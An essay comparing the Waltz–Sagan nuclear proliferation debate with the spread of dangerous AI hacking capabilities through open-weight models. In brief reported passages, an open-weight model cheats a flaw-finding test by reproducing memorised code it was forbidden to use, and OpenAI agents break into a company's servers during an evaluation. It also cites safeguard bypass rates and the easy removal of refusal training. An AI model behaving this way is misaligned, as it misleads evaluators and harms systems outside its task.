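# Does widespread access to dangerous capabilities stabilise deterrence or raise accident risk?

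## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Deterrence means preventing an attack by giving the would-be attacker reason to expect that it will lose more than it gains. Since the early 1980s, political scientists have argued over whether the spread of nuclear weapons to more states strengthens deterrence or mainly makes it more likely that a weapon goes off. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar question, because AI models can carry out computer attacks that until recently took skilled people, and some of the most capable models are free to download. A dangerous capability here means the ability to cause mass harm, for example through hacking, biological weapons or autonomous weapons. A holder is any state, company, group or person able to use such a capability. Wide access means that there are many holders, including private ones. Whether wide access makes holders cautious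 or makes disasters more likely may depend on how far the developer of an AI system controls what the system does and who uses it.

### Waltz and Sagan

The optimistic side of the nuclear dispute, which scholars call proliferation optimism, goes back to a 1981 paper by Kenneth Waltz, an American scholar of international relations, subtitled "More May Be Better". As Knopf (2002) sets out the argument in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, nuclear war would do so much harm, and so obviously, that the leaders of any state will go to great lengths to avoid it. They will not attack a rival that might have even a few weapons left to fire back, and they will take good care of their own weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) quotes Waltz's view that gradual spread is better than either no spread or rapid spread.

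Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, replied to Waltz with a pessimistic view in a 1993 book on nuclear accidents and a 1994 article on the perils of proliferation. Pessimists agree with Waltz that no state sets out to fight a nuclear war. But Sagan argued that the military organisations that look after the weapons have biases that incline them towards preventive war and lead them to neglect protecting the weapons against attack, accident and unauthorised use. The problem is with command and control, meaning the people, rules and devices that determine who can use a weapon and when. Proliferation pessimism is the view that, for reasons like these, more nuclear states make nuclear use more likely.

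The historical record has not settled the matter. When Knopf wrote, no two nuclear-armed states had ever fought a full-scale war; optimists credited deterrence for that, and pessimists thought it was partly luck. In his Arms Control Wonk post, Michael Krepon called the contest unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. His remark describes the stakes but is little help in judging the odds. Knopf makes the more useful point that nuclear weapons can push towards caution and towards accident at the same time, so proving one effect stronger does not make the other disappear. Someone who accepts everything Waltz wrote about caution still has to ask how much accident risk nuclear weapons create.

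### Two ways to deter and four routes to disaster

Waltz had in mind deterrence by punishment, which prevents an attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat works only if the victim can still carry it out after being hit, so it requires a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Optimists think this is easy to arrange because nuclear weapons are fairly small, a state can move or hide them, and an attacker who is not certain of destroying all of them has reason to hold off. Deterrence by punishment also requires that the victim can tell who attacked and that the attacker has something to lose.

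Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by making it likely to fail. Missile interceptors, vaccines against biological weapons and fixes for software flaws are all meant to do this. Denial can discourage even an attacker whom nobody could identify. How much it can achieve depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Waltz thought little of denial in the nuclear case. Krepon quotes him as holding that national missile defences are more dangerous than the slow spread of nuclear weapons.

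Optimists and pessimists largely agree on what has to go right. In Knopf's summary, nobody must launch a preventive attack on a state while it is building its arsenal, the arsenal must be able to survive a first strike, and there must be no accidental or unauthorised use. Disaster can therefore come by several routes:

- Deliberate use: a holder decides to attack. This covers a preventive attack on a rival that is still arming, a pre-emptive attack by a government that expects to be hit first, and a criminal who turns a hacking model on a hospital.
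- Unauthorised use: someone who has no authority to use the capability does so anyway, such as a rogue officer, or an employee who runs a model that the company had locked away.
- Accident: harm follows that nobody chose. A bomb could go off in an aircraft crash. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers step by step with little supervision, could attack a system that had nothing to do with its task.
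- Escalation through misreading: a holder takes something harmless, or something minor, for a serious attack and responds to it. The standard nuclear example is a false radar warning in a state that plans to launch before incoming missiles land.

Fear of retaliation can directly deter deliberate use, because someone is deciding whether to strike. It can reduce accidents and unauthorised use only indirectly, by prompting owners to buy better locks and train more careful crews. Waltz expected owners to take such precautions, but Sagan doubted they would. Fear can make things worse when an owner wrongly believes an attack is coming, because those most afraid of being struck are also the most tempted to fire early.

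### How people get access to an AI capability

The weights of an AI model are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most users of the strongest models instead use a hosted service, which keeps the weights on computers the developer controls. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, and the developer can read this traffic, block some requests and close accounts.

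An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, acknowledges that this benefits users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model to a task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also notes that release permanently removes the developer's ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation, choose who uses the model, or withdraw it.

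The newsletter Technically reports that the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba passed a billion downloads on one public registry by March 2026, with 153.6 million in February alone. Download counts overstate the number of people who have the models, and having a model's files doesn't guarantee being able to run it. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, cites a recommended set-up of 64 or more specialised chips. On the index used in that article, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it. People without the hardware can rent time from companies that host open models, but those companies can choose to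 monitor use and refuse requests, much as a developer could.

Dangerous capabilities can also spread through theft. An intruder or insider who copies a closed model's weights has the same access as someone who downloads an open model's, and the developer may not notice the theft because the original weights are still in place.

Distillation lets a laboratory copy some of a model's capabilities without having its weights. The laboratory sends many requests to another developer's hosted model and trains its own model on the answers. How much of the recent spread of capability comes from distillation is in dispute. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be an illegal distillation of two closed American models. Z.ai did not respond.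 The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who found Kimi K3's results impossible to explain through distillation alone. Neither claim is proof. If distillation does work well, developers who sell access to a model also give their customers some means of copying it.

### Control over use and control over behaviour

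Control over use is a developer's ability to decide who uses its AI system, watch what they do and withdraw access. Anthropic used this control in 2026 after finding that people had used its model Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could do so because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees.

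Control over behaviour is a developer's ability to make its AI system act as the developer intends. Failures illustrate it most clearly. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular of how well GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, finds flaws in software. Irregular explicitly forbade the model to output code reproduced from memory. Even with no malicious user involved, the model repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and reached correct answers that way.

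A developer can control who uses a model without controlling how the model behaves, or the reverse. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI had full control over who was using its system but failed to control what the system did. In the reverse case, a model does exactly what it is told, but its user is someone the developer doesn't know. Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over use. It also weakens control over behaviour, because AISI finds that anyone who has the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

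### How wide access is now

Researchers measure the spread of AI capability by a time lag, which is how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight model does today. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure for general ability, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, so open-weight models are probably further behind the ones laboratories have in private.

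*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar result: an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, based on Epoch AI's own index, which also combines many tests into one score. But the estimate depends a good deal on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the open models' lag.

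For hacking, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the networks had no active defenders. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 comparable in hacking to the same closed model that AISI had named for the short tasks.

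Epoch AI's estimate, published on 16 October 2026, is that open models lag closed ones by six to seven months in hacking. The estimate uses an index that adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the group's general set, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two closed models from March and April at 157 and 162, while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests. The longer lag does not necessarily mean that open models had fallen further behind since July, because the two bodies used different tests and models. A gap of four to seven months fits both estimates.

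A case from 2026 illustrates such a lag. In April Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it to selected defenders so that they could repair their software first. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. These researchers work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in the comparison. But Lambert (2026), who thinks that many warnings about open models have been exaggerated, agrees in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold. GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so the two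 are similar but not equal.

Meanwhile, the closed models have kept improving. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated network in every run they completed, where an older one had failed every time. The typical successful run by the newer of the two cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no human defenders were on watch, so the result does not apply directly to a well-guarded company. If the lag holds, models with similar abilities may be available for download some months from now.

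### Scarce weapons and copied models

Nuclear weapons are scarce because building one takes rare material and a large industrial effort. A state that gives one away has one fewer, and inspectors can in principle count them. An AI model is a file, so copying it takes only storage and bandwidth and leaves the original in place, and nobody can count the copies or recall them. The hardware to run the largest models is still scarce, which slows the spread of their use more than the spread of their possession.

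Governments have begun to plan on this basis. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026) read the warning as an admission that nobody can restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users any longer. The speed at which a capability spreads may matter as much to Waltz's argument as the number of holders. Waltz thought nuclear weapons were unlikely to spread faster than their new owners could adjust to them, and he was writing about governments, each with a country to lose. An open-weight release can add thousands of holders in a day, and nobody could identify most of them.

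## How the spread of a weapon can make its holders cautious

### Waltz's argument step by step

Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because their effects are easy to foresee. In his account, leaders enter conventional wars hoping to win and expecting to survive if they lose. Germany and France both hoped for victory in 1914. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 even though its victory depended on several events that were possible but not very likely. Nuclear weapons leave much less room for such hope. An enemy that can deliver ten warheads can wreck about ten cities, and a leader who misjudges that number by two or three will still reach the same decision.

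A small force can therefore deter a much larger one. More than a quarter of Syria's people lived in three cities when Waltz wrote, and he doubted that any government would risk sudden losses on that scale.

An attacker can be sure of destroying every weapon only if it knows how many there are, where each one is, and that none will move or fire before the strike lands. In Waltz's example, a poor state can make this harder by deploying ten real weapons and ten dummies. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles on the island, but would not promise 100%.

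One objection is that a government that has already lost cities gains nothing by firing back and may lose the rest, so a ruthless attacker might count on it not to retaliate. Waltz replied that the attacker would be risking its own country on a guess, and that even a modest chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. He also thought that states usually care more about keeping their own territory than others do about taking it. But he accepted that nuclear threats protect only what plainly belongs to the state making them.

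Waltz concluded that nuclear-armed states will avoid even small wars with each other, because pursuing a big gain would invite retaliation and a small gain isn't worth the risk of escalation. This requires only that leaders dread catastrophe, not that they be especially rational. Waltz pointed out that even Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, stopped goading Britain once it looked as though British troops might come.

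In *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of Waltz's later book with Sagan, the historian Marc Trachtenberg disputes Waltz's assumption that one side attacks and the other defends. Many wars begin because neither side will back down and each expects the other to. If both governments believe nuclear weapons make their opponent cautious, both have a reason to stand firm. Trachtenberg notes that Soviet policy hardened after the first Soviet bomb in 1949. He also thinks the United States would probably have invaded Cuba in 1962 without a settlement, even though it expected some of the missiles there to be working. If he is right, fear of retaliation made American leaders more careful but did not rule out an attack.

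### Why the spread has to be slow

Waltz preferred that nuclear weapons spread gradually, and did not want the United States to hand them out, because he thought states need time to learn to live with the weapons and to understand the limits they place on everyone. When he wrote, 35 years into the nuclear age, seven states had them, counting India and Israel. Since then Pakistan and North Korea have joined them, and South Africa has built a small arsenal and dismantled it. All the evidence for and against Waltz's argument therefore comes from a period of slow spread, and nobody knows whether the argument would hold if dozens of states armed at once.

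The slowness of building nuclear weapons also affects who gets them. A programme needs years of funding and a large team of scientists and engineers, and Waltz thought that governments struggling to stay in power would rarely start one. The difficulty excludes some of the potential holders people fear most, though a programme begun in calm years may still succeed during political turmoil.

### Attacks on states that are still arming

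One of the three requirements Knopf lists, avoiding accidental and unauthorised use, depends on how states' own organisations handle their weapons. The other two, freedom from preventive attack and the ability to survive a first strike, depend largely on what rivals do and can be checked against a fair amount of history.

According to Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Most of these attacks came during wars already under way. The exceptions include Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and of a Syrian reactor in 2007. President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s. In the 1980s, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta,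 but India called it off at the last minute.

Soon after the Osiraq raid, Waltz argued that a preventive strike would look most promising early in a nuclear programme, when the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but that it would achieve little. The target could start again, so the attacker would have to be ready to keep striking or to occupy the country. He thought the raid had made Arab states more determined to get nuclear weapons and more likely to hide their work.

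Fuhrmann finds that strikes are more likely when the two states have a history of violent conflict and the target is authoritarian. Attacks are also easier when there is only one main site to destroy, as in Iraq and Syria. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) find that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter governments that saw a serious threat in the other state's programme. This poses a problem for Waltz's argument, because the fear of nuclear attack that makes a state cautious towards an armed rival also gives it a reason to strike a rival that is still developing weapons.

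Iran is the largest test so far. According to the Israeli institute INSS (2025), Iran was probably only a few months from an initial nuclear capability, but its leader did not order a bomb, apparently because he feared war with Israel and the United States. Israel attacked anyway on 13 June 2025. About a week later, the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that neither government presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

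The fighting ended after twelve days, but the two countries struck again in February 2026. The resulting war was still going on in November and had killed at least 8,000 people, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has had no access to Iran's enrichment sites since June 2025. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where one underground plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. No one outside Iran seems to know what became of more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. In *The Iran War*, the Belfer Center estimates that Iran's stock is enough for more than ten bombs and judges that the government is more determined than ever to build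 them. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, says only that the war might have hardened the government's resolve.

Much of this fits what Waltz wrote about Osiraq, in that the attackers had to come back and the target became more secretive. But he had hoped that the difficulty of such strikes would keep states from trying them, and in Iran's case it did not. The gradual spread he preferred gives other states time to adjust, but it also leaves a state that takes years to arm exposed to attack during those years. Iran had chosen gradual progress because it seemed safer than trying to build a bomb quickly.

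Statistical work also points to danger while a state is acquiring nuclear weapons. In *Conventional Wisdom?*, Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012) studied armed conflict from 1945 to 2001 and concluded that having nuclear weapons brings a state many benefits but that getting them is often violent. Attacks on a state's nuclear sites are rarer once it has the weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking China's sites in 1969 but decided against it. Such attacks still happen, however. Fuhrmann records that in 1991 Iraq fired missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona, even though Israel already had nuclear weapons. The missiles came nowhere near the reactor.

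### How often both sides could retaliate

Optimists regard a second-strike force as easy to build. In a working paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) examined every pair of nuclear-armed states in each year from 1950 to 1992, a total of 624 observations, and recorded whether each state had missiles, bombers or submarines that could reach the other. In 51% of observations, at least one state lacked a reliable way to reach the other. This is a lenient test of a second-strike force, because a state with missiles of sufficient range passes even if a surprise attack would destroy them all.

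By this measure, many nuclear-armed states went for years without a reliable way to retaliate, yet no nuclear war followed. The possibility of an improvised reply, such as a bomb in a ship's hold, may have been enough to deter an attack, or the world may have been lucky. Another explanation is that many pairs of these states, such as Britain and France, had no reason to attack each other. The figures show that secure arsenals take longer to build than Waltz implied, but they are a poor guide to the danger in the meantime.

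### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are a better test because they are neighbours and enemies. They fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) recounts the Kargil conflict, which came a year later in Kashmir, a region both countries claim. Pakistani forces had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and more than a thousand people died. India had the stronger conventional forces but kept them on its own side of the line.

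Scholars disagree about why India showed restraint at Kargil. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, compare two prominent accounts. S. Paul Kapur cites India's army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, who said that political leaders wanted international support and thought restraint would win it. Sumit Ganguly finds this implausible, because the Indian public was angry, an election was coming and the government had few qualms about using force. He infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons held India back, though he admits that no public statement proves it. Bailo and Goldsmith conclude that the available evidence is not enough to choose between the two accounts. Gerchicoff, in a case study, takes India's restraint as confirmation of Waltz, but it is so only if Ganguly's inference is right.

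Later crises followed a similar course, but with more force. In 2019 India bombed a target at Balakot in Pakistan after an attack in Kashmir killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops. In April 2025 attackers struck tourists in Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, and in May it hit what it described as terrorist sites across Pakistan. An article in the Yale Review of International Studies notes that both governments pulled back each time.

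India and Pakistan have not fought a full-scale war since their 1998 tests, as Waltz would expect. His exception for disputed territory can also cover the fighting in Kashmir, but it does not so easily cover Indian strikes on Pakistan proper. India stayed on its side of the Line of Control during the 1999 Kargil conflict, hit one place beyond Kashmir in 2019 and hit several in 2025. If fear of escalation explains India's restraint at Kargil, that fear seems to have restrained it less by 2025.

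### How secure arsenals might permit smaller wars

One explanation for such fighting is the stability-instability paradox, an idea associated with the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. If both sides have second-strike forces, neither will start a nuclear war. Knowing this, both may feel freer to fight with conventional weapons.

Kroenig and Trager give a simple model of how this could work. Two states dispute something worth 1, and the first state has a share *q* of it. If the first state starts a conventional war, it wins everything with probability *p* and bears a cost *c*, so the war is worth *p* − *c* to it. Once war begins, either side can launch a nuclear first strike. For the first state, a strike brings victory with probability *b* at a cost of *n*(1 − *b*), where *n* is the cost of a nuclear war in which the strike fails completely. The better the strike is at disarming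 the enemy, the higher *b* is and the lower the cost.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that *q* is 0.4, *p* is 0.6, *c* is 0.1 and *n* is 5. A conventional war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the first state, which is better than the 0.4 it has now. If its nuclear first strike would succeed with probability 0.95, the strike is worth 0.95 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.7, so in a war the first state would rather use nuclear weapons. Its opponent can see this and would try to fire first. Because both expect any war to turn nuclear, the first state leaves things as they are.

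Suppose the opponent hides its weapons better, and the probability that a first strike succeeds falls to 0.6. A first strike is then worth 0.6 − 5 × 0.4 = −1.4. If the opponent has no reason to strike first either, a conventional war can stay conventional, so the first state starts one. Protecting the weapons has removed the danger of nuclear war, and with it the fear that was preventing a conventional war.

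In Kroenig and Trager's data, pairs in which each side could reach the other had a military dispute in 10% of years, against 4% for the other pairs. With other factors held constant, the estimated yearly probability of a dispute rose from 0.05% to 0.5%. But the margins of error are wide and overlap, and there were only 46 disputes. Disputes in this dataset also include mere threats and shows of force.

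Robert Powell, another American political scientist, offers nearly the opposite explanation of Kargil. As Bailo and Goldsmith describe it, India did not use its full conventional strength because the conflict might have turned nuclear, and this allowed Pakistan to fight on a small scale. In this account Pakistan benefits from the danger of nuclear war, whereas in Kroenig and Trager's model the absence of that danger makes room for fighting. Making both arsenals more secure might therefore reduce smaller conflicts if Powell is right, but would increase them if Kroenig and Trager are.

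Nuclear-armed rivals can also fight through proxies. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure of indirect conflict to existing datasets and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. They think earlier studies gave mixed results partly because those studies left out such conflicts. Some of the violence that nuclear weapons prevent between their owners may therefore occur in other countries instead.

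### Statistical studies of nuclear-armed pairs

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) provides the best-known statistical support for Waltz. Rauchhaus compared pairs of states across the international system, according to whether neither, one or both had nuclear weapons. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one state had them. When both did, war was much less likely, although the states took more risks in disputes short of war.

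The finding did not hold up well when Bell and Miller (2015) reanalysed the same data in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. They found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs. In an earlier summary (Bell and Miller, 2013), they explain that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. They also point out that nuclear-armed states have other reasons not to fight, since many are far apart and a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous anyway. Once they allowed for how much each pair had fought before acquiring the weapons, they saw little sign of the stability-instability paradox either.

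Bell and Miller did find some evidence that nuclear-armed states get into more low-level conflicts with states that have no nuclear weapons, mostly new opponents. A later reanalysis, *Does the bomb really embolden?*, handles differences between pairs of states in another way and finds a weaker emboldening effect, along with a deterrent effect. Because the results change this much with the method, none of them should be given much weight.

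There are few cases to study. Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons at some time between 1954 and 2010, and 25 of these had no recorded conflict. Wars are rare even between hostile states, so a real deterrent effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Bell and Miller's result therefore does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect.

It is just as hard to choose what to compare these pairs with. There were 13,813 pairs in which neither state had nuclear weapons, and most of them, like Tanzania and Turkey, had nothing to fight about. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale of conflict, nuclear-armed pairs averaged 0.25, compared with 0.01 for pairs without nuclear weapons. States seek nuclear weapons largely because they have dangerous enemies, and they would probably have fought more than most even without the weapons, so this difference doesn't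 show that the weapons cause conflict.

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to avoid this problem by using synthetic control. For each pair they studied, they combined data from other pairs into an artificial one whose level of conflict matched the real pair's before it went nuclear. They then compared conflict in the two after that point. They could do this for India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States, and conflict rose as the paradox predicts in only one of the three. The comparison is fairer than Rauchhaus's, but three cases are too few to establish a general rule.

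Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, looked only at international crises, covering all those from 1945 to 2000. They found that the opponents of nuclear-armed states were slower to turn to violence. Having the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, but states still developing them had more crises than others. Of the studies here, this one is closest to the pattern in the individual cases, where other states were cautious towards those that had the bomb, while states still developing it ran into trouble.

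No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so the studies provide little evidence about the event that matters most. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, suggests that 1% is not an outlandish guess for the annual risk of nuclear war during the Cold War. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years from the first Soviet bomb to 2026 would be 46%. The long peace therefore fits Waltz's view, but would not be surprising even if he were badly wrong.

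### Should American allies have their own weapons?

Waltz's argument is most attractive for stable countries that fear a nuclear-armed neighbour and doubt that the United States would defend them. Britain and France kept or built nuclear weapons partly because they were not sure that an American president would risk American cities for European ones. Their decisions did not break up NATO, and neither country used its weapons recklessly. Waltz thought that a security guarantee backed by American troops was the best way to persuade a country to do without nuclear weapons, but he doubted that Americans wanted to station troops in many more countries. He argued that if they were unwilling to do so, they should not expect to decide how other countries defend themselves.

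John Mearsheimer, another American scholar of international relations, used similar reasoning in 1993 to argue that Ukraine, which was not an American ally, should keep a nuclear deterrent. Rendall accepts that this might have discouraged a Russian attack. But he objects that even a small yearly risk of nuclear war becomes a near certainty if it never falls, so protecting one generation of Ukrainians this way would have led to a later generation losing its cities. Russia's invasion in 2022 makes the near-term benefit look larger than it did when Rendall wrote, but his objection about the long run still applies.

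A more immediate problem is that an ally could be attacked while it is still building its weapons. In Fuhrmann's record, every country without nuclear weapons whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic, which is somewhat reassuring for democratic allies. But a new nuclear state might lack the protection that Britain and France had. Waltz says the Soviet Union could hardly have destroyed their young arsenals because the United States had its own. An ally that starts a programme because it no longer trusts the American guarantee would need that guarantee to hold until its weapons were ready.

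## How weak command and control leads to accidents

Waltz expected states to take good care of their nuclear weapons. But air forces, missile crews and weapons laboratories do that work, and Sagan doubts that such organisations reliably do what is best for the state. In his half of their joint book, he points out that large organisations rely on routines because they can't think through every decision. Their members look for problems where they have found them before, settle for the first acceptable solution and pursue whatever targets they can measure. Groups within the military also have different goals and compete for money, independence and credit, as a missile crew does with its headquarters or an air force with a navy.

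### Normal accidents

Sagan took much of his argument about accidents from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* deals with hazardous technologies such as nuclear power stations, chemical plants and oil tankers. Perrow argued that a system will have a serious accident sooner or later if it combines two features:

- Complex interactions: parts of the system affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand.
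- Tight coupling: steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

When a system has complex interactions and is also tightly coupled, so that there is little time to correct mistakes, small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw and do damage before anybody understands them. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, though they may still be rare. Either feature alone is easier to manage. Most mistakes at a university, which is full of complex interactions, can wait until somebody sorts them out. The operators of a simple production line can usually see what has gone wrong, even if the line is tightly coupled.

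Sagan thinks that large nuclear arsenals are both complex and tightly coupled. They are complex because they need so many weapons, sensors and communication links. They are tightly coupled on purpose, because a government that wants to be sure it can retaliate has to be able to do it fast. This readiness helps to deter an enemy, but it also leaves less time to notice a mistake.

### Can good management prevent them?

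Other scholars, the high-reliability theorists, think that good design and management can prevent serious accidents even with very dangerous technology. They cite American aircraft carriers as proof, according to a review of *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan's 1993 book comparing the two views. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what such organisations have in common. They keep several independent channels for communicating and deciding, and give the people closest to a danger the authority to respond to it. They also recruit people who fit a culture of safety, train constantly, and study past accidents and near misses.

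Some of this advice fits nuclear weapons badly. A sailor who stops a carrier landing over a false alarm does little harm, but giving a missile officer the authority to respond to a danger could mean giving that officer the authority to fire. Carrier crews also learn from thousands of landings, whereas nobody has had practice at fighting a nuclear war. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue more generally that the conclusions of high-reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

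Sagan objects to the advice even where it seems to fit. Backup devices make a system harder to understand, and organisations sometimes add them only to look active after an accident or because a unit wants the budget. Commanders find it easier to blame an operator than to change a procedure, so operators learn to keep quiet about mistakes. A strong organisational culture can lead to contempt for critics and, at worst, cover-ups.

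His best example of a backup that created a new danger comes from Thule in Greenland, where the United States built radars to warn of Soviet missiles. If the link to the radars went dead, officers in America could not tell whether their communications had failed or a Soviet bomb had destroyed the base. NORAD, the North American air defence command, therefore put sensors at Thule to report a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and wanted its own source of warning, also kept a B-52 circling overhead.

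That B-52 belonged to a force on airborne alert, so it carried hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed on the base and one of its bombs had gone off, headquarters would have lost both the radar link and contact with the aircraft, and the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion. All three signals would have pointed to a Soviet attack, and Sagan writes that nobody at headquarters had imagined this could happen.

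In January 1968 a B-52 crashed on sea ice a few miles from Thule. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Civilian leaders then ended the airborne alert, but Strategic Air Command still planned to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

### October 1962

Sagan regarded the United States as a hard test of his theory, because it had a highly professional military under firm civilian control. He reasoned that if American forces had serious safety problems, other countries' forces probably had worse ones. Much of his evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis.

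When the Cuban missile crisis began, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had ten test missiles in place. Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of them. The tenth, an Atlas, was due for a test flight later that week, and nobody cancelled it. Its crew launched it over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on 26 October. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account that Washington gave no further order for the launch and that senior leaders did not know about it.

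The arming of the nine missiles and the test of the tenth both followed existing plans. Together they were dangerous because Soviet intelligence might have noticed the base arming its missiles and then mistaken the test for the start of an attack. Krepon points out in the Arms Control Wonk post that the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit in 1962, so it may have been luck that the launch did no harm, because nobody in Moscow could see it.

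On 28 October NORAD received a report that a nuclear-armed missile had been launched from Cuba and was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers discovered the mistake only after no explosion followed. A radar operator had put a test tape into the system, and the control room had mistaken the simulation for a real attack. Nobody fired back on the strength of one report, which can count in the military's favour. But a tape that simulated a much larger attack would have given commanders more reason to act before checking.

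During the same crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously breached the safety rules by tampering with their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without anyone else's help. During the investigation that followed, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. Sagan says that the procedures behind all three incidents did not change, and that American commands repeated the same accident-prone operations when they went on alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

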